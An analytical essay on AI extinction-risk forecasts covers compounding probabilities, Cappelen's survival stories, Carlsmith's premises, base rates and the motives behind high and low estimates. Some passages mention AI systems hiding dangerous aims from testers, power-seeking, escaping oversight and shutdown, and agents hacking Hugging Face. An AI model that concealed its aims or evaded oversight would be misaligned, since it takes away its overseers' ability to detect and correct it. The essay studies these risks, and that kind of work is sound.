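Hiding takes good judgment, because a system that overestimates its chances will act too early and get caught. MIRI itself says that the first systems to plot against their testers are fairly bad at it. Suppose five successive models have dangerous aims and each has a 30% chance of revealing them. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one model reveals its aims is 83%. If the same training has given all five the same ability to hide, so that either all of them reveal their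 aims or none do, the probability falls to 30%.

Developers would then have to remove the cause, not just the symptom. MIRI warns that training a system not to show dangerous thoughts can drive them "underground". Other companies would have to respond too. These are good reasons to doubt that iteration will prevent catastrophe, but they depend on how visible the warnings are and how people react to them, which we can't settle by logic.

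### How to get a number above 90%

A forecast above 90% doesn't need an overwhelming argument at any single step. It can come from a list of things that all have to go right. MIRI's essay contains the material for a list of six:

- developers choose an aim that stays safe when a system pursues it to the limit
- they get that aim into the system
- the aim survives as the system becomes more capable
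- people notice if something has gone wrong
- the company responsible stops
- its rivals stop as well

If survival requires all six items, and each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of survival is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The forecast of catastrophe is therefore about 98.4%, even though no single item is assumed to be unlikely.

The same arithmetic can also produce a very low estimate. Suppose catastrophe requires six things: someone builds superintelligence, it has aims of its own, the aims are wrong, they are deadly, nobody catches the problem in time, and the system overcomes all resistance. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. Two people can therefore give every step even odds and still reach opposite extremes.

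Correlation brings them closer together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each item on the survival list has a 90% chance in a careful world and a 10% chance in a careless one. Each item still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all six rises to about 27%, because a world that gets one right will probably get the others right too. The same calculation applies to the six conditions for catastrophe if some common cause makes them all likely or all unlikely.

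| How the six conditions are related | Catastrophe, if survival needs all six | Catastrophe, if catastrophe needs all six |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Partly driven by a common cause, as above | 73% | 27% |
| All happen or none do | 50% | 50% |

The list of six things needed for survival also has a more basic fault. The last three are a backup, needed only if the first three don't all go right, so survival requires either the first three or the last three. If each of the six is an independent coin toss, each group has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding, and the chance that both fail is 7/8 × 7/8, or about 77%. Treating the backup as a further requirement raised the forecast from 77% to 98%.

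Yudkowsky and Soares have criticized people who reach low forecasts by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages. These people may give each stage a middling probability without asking how likely it would be if all the earlier stages had already happened. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the requirements for survival can make the same mistake.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues avoid the confusion between requirements and backups by listing ways humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough. Their forecast covers a few thousand years. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and permanently, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI systems taking political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

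They describe four "survival stories" and raise difficulties for each:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. But progress has been fast, and millions of AI systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But every country and company gains by continuing while the others stop.
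- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist but have no aims that lead them to destroy us. Even an AI that simply left for outer space wouldn't solve the problem for long, because companies would go back to work on one they could use.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. But people and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and over thousands of years small risks add up.

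The paper calculates a forecast by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier stories have failed. This allows for correlation between the failures, provided that the forecaster really estimates each chance on that condition. The paper works through examples with several imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
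|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still needs at least a 75% chance of alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

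They wrote with optimists in mind, but their method makes near-certain forecasts harder to justify than near-zero ones. Even the pessimist in the table gives an estimate far below 90%. A forecaster who gives all four stories the same chance has to put each below 2.6% to reach 90%, while a near-zero forecast needs only a little over 68% for each. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their forecast assumes someone has built superintelligence, which rules out both plateaus. The pessimist's figures for the other two stories, alignment and oversight, then give an 81% chance of destruction. Getting above 90% still requires a chance of about 5% or less for each.

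The argument also depends heavily on its long time span. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and 95% over 3,000 years. If safety improved so that the annual risk halved every century, the total would level off at about 18%. Cappelen and colleagues expect new capabilities to keep creating periods of danger, so they wouldn't assume steady improvement. Still, an argument that relies on thousands of years of accumulated risk can't support near-certain catastrophe in the next few decades.

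The four stories can interfere with each other too. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, there is no ban, and a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity in 2040. Better oversight has made a cultural plateau less likely. A forecaster would be too optimistic if they estimated the chance of a ban by imagining a frightening accident, and the chance of oversight by imagining that it prevents such accidents.

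Leonard Dung, another philosopher, objected that people might survive in a way that isn't on the list, for example if well-behaved AI systems kept the dangerous ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. However, people know from experience why friends miss parties, and they have no such experience of civilizations surviving superintelligence. Adding a fifth story with a 20% chance would lower the pessimist's forecast from 66% to 52%.

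Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that the method starts by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out, whereas most earlier work assumed survival and looked for dangers. Dung suggested using both methods, one for an upper bound and the other for a lower bound.

### Finite pressures

Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveys of AI experts, suspects that people who worry about AI share a habit of mind in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". If there is some pressure to build AI systems with goals, they expect systems that pursue goals without limit. If AI can help to improve AI, they expect the feedback to be explosive. If a regulation wouldn't stop every dangerous project, they consider it worthless. Grace called this a "weak guess" and possibly an unfair one,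 and added that things in the real world usually depend on finite quantities.

The objection has less force when one side is far stronger than the other. A builder will destroy crabgrass just because it grows where he wants to put a building, even if he has no strong desire to destroy it. If a superintelligence had that much power over us and didn't care about us at all, a mild preference for our land or energy could lead it to destroy us.

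It has more force where opposing pressures are of similar size. Companies want AI systems that pursue goals persistently but also stop when told to, because customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores them. AI can speed up AI research, but researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments. Competition discourages a company from pausing, while accidents and public anger encourage it. In each case, a forecaster has to estimate which pressure is stronger and by how much, rather than just point out that one of them exists.

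Near-certainty is most defensible for the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat us, given how MIRI defines the term. It is also fairly defensible to expect very capable systems to pursue goals, since companies are trying to build them that way. The evidence is weaker for the argument's other three links: that the goals would be wrong, that wrong goals would be deadly, and that nobody would catch and correct the problem in time. If someone gives the first two links 95% each and the other three 75% each, assuming in each case that the earlier links hold, the chance of catastrophe is 38%, which would justify drastic precautions. Raising the three weaker links to 90% each gives 66%. Even if the first two links were certain, the other three would have to average about 97% to reach a forecast of 90%, before allowing for a mistake in the argument itself.

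## The case that near-zero risk follows from the evidence

A forecaster can put the risk near zero by judging that just one step in MIRI's argument almost always fails, even if they accept the rest. For example, someone can accept that training often produces the wrong aims and still expect people to catch every dangerous system in time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the thinking of eleven sceptics whom the institute recruited in 2023 for a project on AI. Nine were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. By the end of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

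### Why the sceptics expect survival

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI might follow this pattern. A better model can arrive suddenly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because it wasn't safe to let them learn from crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does harm mainly once people deploy it, so slow deployment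 would give society time to adapt.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. That claim also covers only the AI that people choose to adopt, and OpenAI's agents did not need businesses to reorganize around AI before they could hack Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap in a case for low risk.

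They also doubt that AI could overpower us just by being more intelligent. They think people owe their power more to technology than to intelligence, so people who use AI should be able to keep up with it. They therefore predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* counts these among the essay's predictions that have already failed or soon will. If that is right, people with AI tools may not keep up in other fields either.

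Killing every human would be hard even for a very capable system. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that a plague might miss a remote island or an isolated Amazonian tribe. An AI system could go looking for the survivors, though. Some of the sceptical forecasters added that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These are better reasons to doubt extinction than to doubt a permanent loss of control.

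LeCun doubts that AI systems would want control. Besides citing orangutans, he told TIME that the most intelligent people mostly don't want to lead. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, and researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents tend to seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to such proofs in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The proofs he challenges include one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If the proofs fail, it remains an open question whether AI systems would seek power, which helps a sceptic less than evidence that they wouldn't.

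Finally, the sceptics expect early disasters to provoke a response. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They see the same pattern among companies. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Some people who worry about AI accept part of this argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks alarming failures could lead to new laws, international agreements or bans. He notes that accidents set back nuclear power in the United States, and says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have.

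But people can respond only to harm they can trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media, where regulators were slow partly because nobody could agree on what damage the products had done. Harm from an AI system that hid its actions would be even harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to check it. The first real tests have come with recent incidents in which people lost control of AI systems. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes "a flurry of interest" from laboratories and officials after these incidents, but says it is too early to tell whether this will fix the problem.

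### A low forecast is not a denial

LeCun has called the fear of extinction "preposterous". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls it both wrong and "extremely destructive". The sceptical forecasters were much less dismissive. They gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

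The sceptics' low figure for this century depends on the danger coming late. If they had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, between 2% and 3% would fall before 2100. The 30% covers more than existential catastrophe, but that share is still about 20 times their 0.12%. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Yet their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with the worried group's 2045. So the sceptics expect people to stay in charge for centuries after AI has become better at nearly all mental work. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient. That may explain some of the delay, but 350 years is a very long time for resilience to account for.

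LeCun's criticism of current systems also concerns timing. According to French Tech Journal, he said at VivaTech that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. In a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he said that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their own actions, and that this "might be dangerous". But his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build something better than language models. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason for confidence.

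Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until astronomers took more measurements. However, 2% was the right figure to use until then. The forecast for a speculative risk may change a lot, but that doesn't determine how high it should be now.

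### Choosing a base rate

A base rate is how often events of a similar kind have happened before, and forecasters often start from one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Sceptics can point out that no technology has ever ended humanity. To turn a record of zero into a probability, statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession. If we begin by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then after *n* cases without a catastrophe the chance of one in the next case is

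1 / (*n* + 2)

With 100 major technologies and no extinctions, the rule gives about 1%. But if we count only technologies that could plausibly kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, *n* is 2 and it gives 25%. The 25% mostly reflects the rule's starting point of 50% when there are no cases.

Any count of past extinctions is also biased, because people can only make the count if humanity has survived. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this bias weakened a safety argument for particle colliders. The Earth's survival can't by itself show that such disasters are rare. Smaller disasters are better evidence, because people would have lived to record them. No technological accident has killed even a tenth of humanity, which does support the sceptics.

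The worried group in the institute's project started from the fact that when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, finds this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. Here too, the strength of the evidence depends on which species we count. Perhaps two-thirds of the large mammals died out, but only around one in twenty of all mammal species.

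LeCun's phrase "apocalyptic cult" suggests another comparison, with the many past predictions of the end of the world, all of which were wrong. But people make these predictions whether or not there is any danger, so such a prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change our forecast. The past failures are therefore a reason not to raise our forecast just because Yudkowsky predicts doom, but they are no reason to lower it below what it would have been without him.

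The table shows the result of each choice. The numbers of technologies and prophecies are invented, and the extinction rates are rough. The last column shows what each forecaster's estimate would be after seeing evidence ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

| What the forecaster counts | Starting forecast | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 centuries of human existence, no extinction | 0.03% | 0.3% |
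| 200 prophecies of doom, all false | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 major technologies, none of which ended humanity | 1% | 9% |
| All mammal species, one in twenty lost | 5% | 34% |
| Large mammals, two-thirds lost | 67% | 95% |

These people agree completely about the strength of the evidence, yet their final forecasts are almost as far apart as those of the real forecasters. None of the comparisons is close enough to AI to settle which starting forecast is right. A starting forecast of a few percent seems easier to defend than those in the first and last rows of the table, because the first doesn't account for dangers that earlier centuries lacked, and the last doesn't account for the fact that people are designing AI.

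### Carlsmith's six premises

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project doubted that multi-step theoretical arguments were much use for forecasting. A commenter on the institute's summary suggests that people worried about AI have little choice but to use them, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen. Carlsmith wrote out such an explanation in April 2021 and gave a probability for each step. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization.

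Two years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median estimates. Each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
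| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
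| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the difficulty of making the systems safe. Their low total comes from the last three. They thought people would probably prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, and would almost certainly contain one that did happen. Their 40% for the final premise is partly a moral judgment about how bad a world run by AI systems would be. If they had given that premise Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their six estimates would be 0.5%, still near zero.

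Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". Optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Being certain of the first premise would have raised the original 5% only to 8%, so he had probably become more worried about later premises too. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. The 2021 estimate ran only to 2070 and this one has no deadline, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the longer period.

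In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised Carlsmith's reasoning but called his original 5% estimate "much too low". Soares's own estimate was above 77%. They disagreed partly about the method.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. Yudkowsky wrote about this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

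Yudkowsky thinks that even people who remember to assume success at the earlier stages don't raise their estimates for later stages enough, because imagining a surprise affects us less than seeing one. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so the more stages they list, the lower their final estimate. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will give any ten-stage event a chance of 11% or less. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

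He also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method on cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his figures did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he left out other routes because he could see only one that was at all likely. He had wanted cryonics to work. He also points out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that this works better than guessing the total. He concedes that imagining several surprises at once is hard, and that the "other" reasons for failure in his first version had added up to 75%.

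The same trick works in reverse. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that someone can make almost anything look likely by listing many routes to a disaster, slightly overestimating the probability of each and adding them up. So the fallacy is a reason to check an estimate by making it another way, not evidence that the true chance of catastrophe is high.

Carlsmith rewrote his six premises as three, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to his original figures. He also warned that a short list can hide necessary conditions. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there are other routes to catastrophe, so he treated the product as a lower bound and suggested that he would add a percentage point or two.

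The superforecasters provide a better check, because their overall forecast was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, although multiplying medians can distort the total even when each person's figures are consistent. But a factor of five is small in this dispute, since going from 1% to 90% means multiplying the odds by almost 900. If the superforecasters are badly wrong, most of the error must be in their judgments about the premises.

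### The limit set by argument error

Any calculated forecast assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out what follows if it might not be. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Since *A* is either true or false, the chance of *X* is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

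Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and is 90% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 5% if it is unsound. The forecast should be

0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00509

or about 0.5%. That is 50 times what the argument gave, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the argument more impressive, so that it gives one in a billion, would hardly change the answer. Only a better chance of being sound, or a lower risk if it isn't, would bring the forecast down much.

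Ord and colleagues wrote about very low estimates but noted that very high ones suffer in the same way. If an argument gives a 99.9% chance of doom, and the other two figures stay the same, the result is

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.9041

or about 90%. The chance of survival has risen from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 10.

How confident each side must be in its argument depends on the forecast it would make without it. The next table shows how sure proponents of each of the same two arguments must be that it is sound if they are to keep a near-zero forecast (below 1%) or a near-certain one (above 90%).

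| Risk if the argument is unsound | Soundness needed to stay below 1% | Soundness needed to stay above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 95% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 80% |

Someone who starts from a low base rate needs only an ordinary good argument to stay near zero, but someone who starts from even odds needs an almost perfect one to get there. Almost no argument is strong enough to support the highest forecasts. Even if catastrophe were certain when an argument is sound and 50% likely when it isn't, the argument would have to be 99.8% likely to be sound to support Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

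Arguments are seldom that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Physicists ran one particle collider for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in an important part of its safety case. These fields had data and settled methods. A 90% chance of being sound would be high for an argument about machines that nobody has built, whether it concludes that they will be safe or catastrophic.

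One remedy is to have several arguments, each sufficient to support the conclusion on its own. Ord and colleagues give the example of physicists who argued that any black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Sceptics argue, roughly, that AI systems may not seek power, that people may stop those that do, and that killing everyone may be too hard for the rest. If each of these barriers to extinction has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%.

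But all three protections are more likely to hold if AI improves slowly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it improves abruptly, and that each protection has a 30% chance of holding if it does and an 85% chance if it doesn't. Each protection still has about an 80% chance of holding overall, but the probability that all three fail rises to 3.7%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the abrupt case, so a near-zero forecast depends heavily on ruling that case out.

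## The view that interests and identity shape the numbers

Nobody can yet check how likely AI is to improve abruptly, or whether a long argument about superintelligence is sound. Forecasters must rely on judgment, which makes it easy for anyone who wants a particular answer to reach it. People on both sides accuse their opponents of doing this, and a few have admitted to something similar.

### Motives alleged behind high forecasts

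Many critics think that frightening forecasts help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies planning trillion-dollar share sales need to look as if they own the most powerful technology in history, and that saying it could end humanity makes it sound powerful. He thinks the warnings from Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls such talk "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Its writer, Richard Seymour, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Both writers claim that the forecasts are useful to the companies, which doesn't require anyone to be lying and leaves open whether that usefulness influenced the forecasts.

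The evidence that fear sells AI is thin. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer to organize book clubs and write children's fan letters. Investors may want something different from customers. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that Amodei had warned Anthropic's new shareholders, who still valued the company at more than $2 trillion. But a company evidently doesn't have to frighten people to do well out of AI. Investors have also made Nvidia, which supplies the chips, the most valuable company in the world, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world.

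Others suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. Stoller (2026) says in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the people building AI might decide how governments regulate it, and that this is a more immediate danger than extinction. Huang also thinks the warnings are about rules, and said that the people giving them are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

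Huang said it made no sense to him that these people would stir up such fear, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know their motives. This is another inference from a failed search, since he couldn't think of an honest reason for the warnings and concluded that there wasn't one.

Attention is a further motive. Shendruk thinks somebody is probably benefiting from talk of extinction, because it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. She points to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a scam in which an 86-year-old lost nearly $1 million. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blames the press, saying its obsession with doomsday diverts attention from the failure of American regulators. If journalists prefer alarming forecasts, the public will hear more of them, even if no forecaster has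 changed a number to get attention.

LeCun's complaint about effective altruism is more about loyalty and money. He pointed out to Forlini that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. These connections show how money and friendship could influence a forecast, but not that they have done so.

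*The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar point about the Rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better. Karpf says that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to it. He accepts that they sincerely believe AI might end humanity, but doesn't think their belief is a reason for anyone else to share it. If they learned the idea from each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of people reaching that view independently. Some forecasters have indeed treated other people's opinions as a crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change their own forecast.

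An apocalyptic cause can also make a person's life feel important. Jacobin claims that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect calling their own work "maximally important". But the belief can also make people miserable. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at leading AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. People often find meaning in things that make them miserable, so this distress doesn't rule out the search for meaning as a motive, though it does make comfort an unlikely one.

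### Motives alleged behind low forecasts

Profit is the most obvious reason to want a low forecast. After Huang's remarks, Hong notes that Nvidia's value has risen with demand for AI. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, sees both the hardware companies' attacks on the warnings and the AI companies' calls to slow down as part of one struggle over money and the power to write the rules.

LeCun has a financial stake too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointedly mentions that he "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn’t worried". Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that in June he was raising $1 billion for his company while warning that other AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion". His belief that language models are a dead end helps justify both his low forecast and his company's existence. But he held it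 before he founded the company, so it may be why he founded it.

His forecast stayed low after he left Meta, but this is weak evidence that his employer hadn't influenced him, because he moved to another company that sells AI and his incentives hardly changed. A better test would be whether his forecast stayed low after a few years away from such companies.

Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to hope the risk is small, because a large risk would justify more regulation. Huang calls AI safety mainly an engineering problem and wants governments to apply existing laws before they write new ones. This position is consistent with a low forecast, regardless of whether the position or the forecast came first.

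Pride is harder to detect. In 2023, TIME asked LeCun whether being right about neural networks, after other researchers had dismissed them for years, had made him more sure of his current opinions. He replied that he had always been "somewhat opinionated". Pride in having built a technology could also make its dangers unpleasant to consider, which would affect Hinton and Bengio as much as LeCun.

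People may also avoid the subject because taking it seriously would demand too much of them. Coxon accused many former colleagues at OpenAI of this, or something close to it, when he wrote that they had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Outsiders can't easily tell avoidance from disagreement, since the person carries on as before in both cases, so the best evidence comes from people who describe their own avoidance.

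### Three admissions

Gowers wrote in October 2026 that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about extinction from AI, because it might force him to accept moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. For the same reason, he never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. Years later he cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found himself caring more about animals. The argument for animals was no stronger by then, but accepting it would have required less change in his diet.

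This is good evidence that avoidance can keep an intelligent person from examining the risk, but not that examining it leads to a high forecast. Gowers says he is still far too uncertain to recommend any particular view. He also agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute before he began to read seriously about the danger. A sceptic could therefore raise the opposite suspicion, that he took on a role in AI safety and then found reasons for it.

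Bengio's admission is less specific. Alexander reports that when Bengio began campaigning in 2023, he said he "regretted his life’s work". This suggests he thinks he neglected the danger for too long, but we can't tell from it whether he had been avoiding the subject, as Gowers had, or had seen too little evidence to worry before language models became so capable.

LeCun told TIME that "working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent". He added that it also showed him what motivated people at the company, which outsiders often got wrong. He was discussing his controversial opinions in general and whether someone could work at Meta ethically, not whether Meta had lowered his forecast of extinction. Still, he accepted that an employer can both bias and inform the same person, which makes it hard to correct for the bias.

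All three were explaining why they had been, or might be, unworried. That doesn't prove motives mostly push forecasts down. People find it easiest to admit the motives behind a view they have given up, and Gowers and Bengio had both become more worried. Someone who had left AI safety after losing their fear might admit to having enjoyed the importance of the cause.

### Selection or bias

Safety researchers tend to give higher forecasts than people who build AI. This may be partly because people choose jobs that fit what they already believe, and not only because their jobs shape their beliefs. Someone who already thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to work on preventing it, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can build AI with a clear conscience.

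Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young researchers are very worried, and that half of them go into safety, along with 5% of the others. The safety field then has 50 worried people out of 95, or 53%, compared with under 6% of the rest, even though nobody has changed their mind. A similar gap could arise if 95 people went into safety at random and the work then frightened about 40 of them. A survey taken afterwards, such as Field's, can't distinguish between these two explanations.

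To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow individuals over time.

| What researchers could do | Expected result if people choose jobs to fit their beliefs | Expected result if jobs change beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask students for forecasts before they choose a job, and again two years later | The future safety workers are already more worried, and the gap stays about the same | The gap appears or grows after they start work |
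| Compare people who won a place on a safety fellowship with those who just missed one | The two groups go on giving similar forecasts | The winners become more worried |
| Follow safety workers who lose their jobs because a funder runs out of money | Their forecasts stay where they were | Their forecasts fall |

Even the results in the last column wouldn't prove bias. Safety workers study how AI systems fail, so they might become more worried because of what they had learned. To tell the difference, the researchers would also have to ask them to forecast smaller events that can be checked. Learning would be the better explanation if the new safety workers became more accurate about those events, and bias would be if they only became more pessimistic.

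Without such a study, the best evidence comes from a few people who stated their views before they had the job. Alexander points out that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist and Amodei wasn't working in technology. Jacobin itself says that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Carlsmith's forecast had passed 10% more than three years before he announced his move to Anthropic, though he was already working for a foundation that funded AI safety research. In these cases the fear came before the job, so the company's interests can't have created it, though they could have sustained it.

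The evidence from 2013 is much weaker against the charge about identity. Amodei was debating strategy for Yudkowsky's institute with other people who cared about AI safety, which is what Karpf would expect. Alexander, who rejects the charges about money and regulation as "clearly false", is himself a prominent Rationalist.

Selection can distort a group's average even if every member is honest. A survey of only safety researchers will overstate the average risk forecast among AI researchers as a whole, and a survey of only the staff at a company that hires optimists will understate it. Departures make the distortion worse, because if the most frightened employees resign, as Coxon did, the average forecast among those who remain falls even though nobody has become less afraid.

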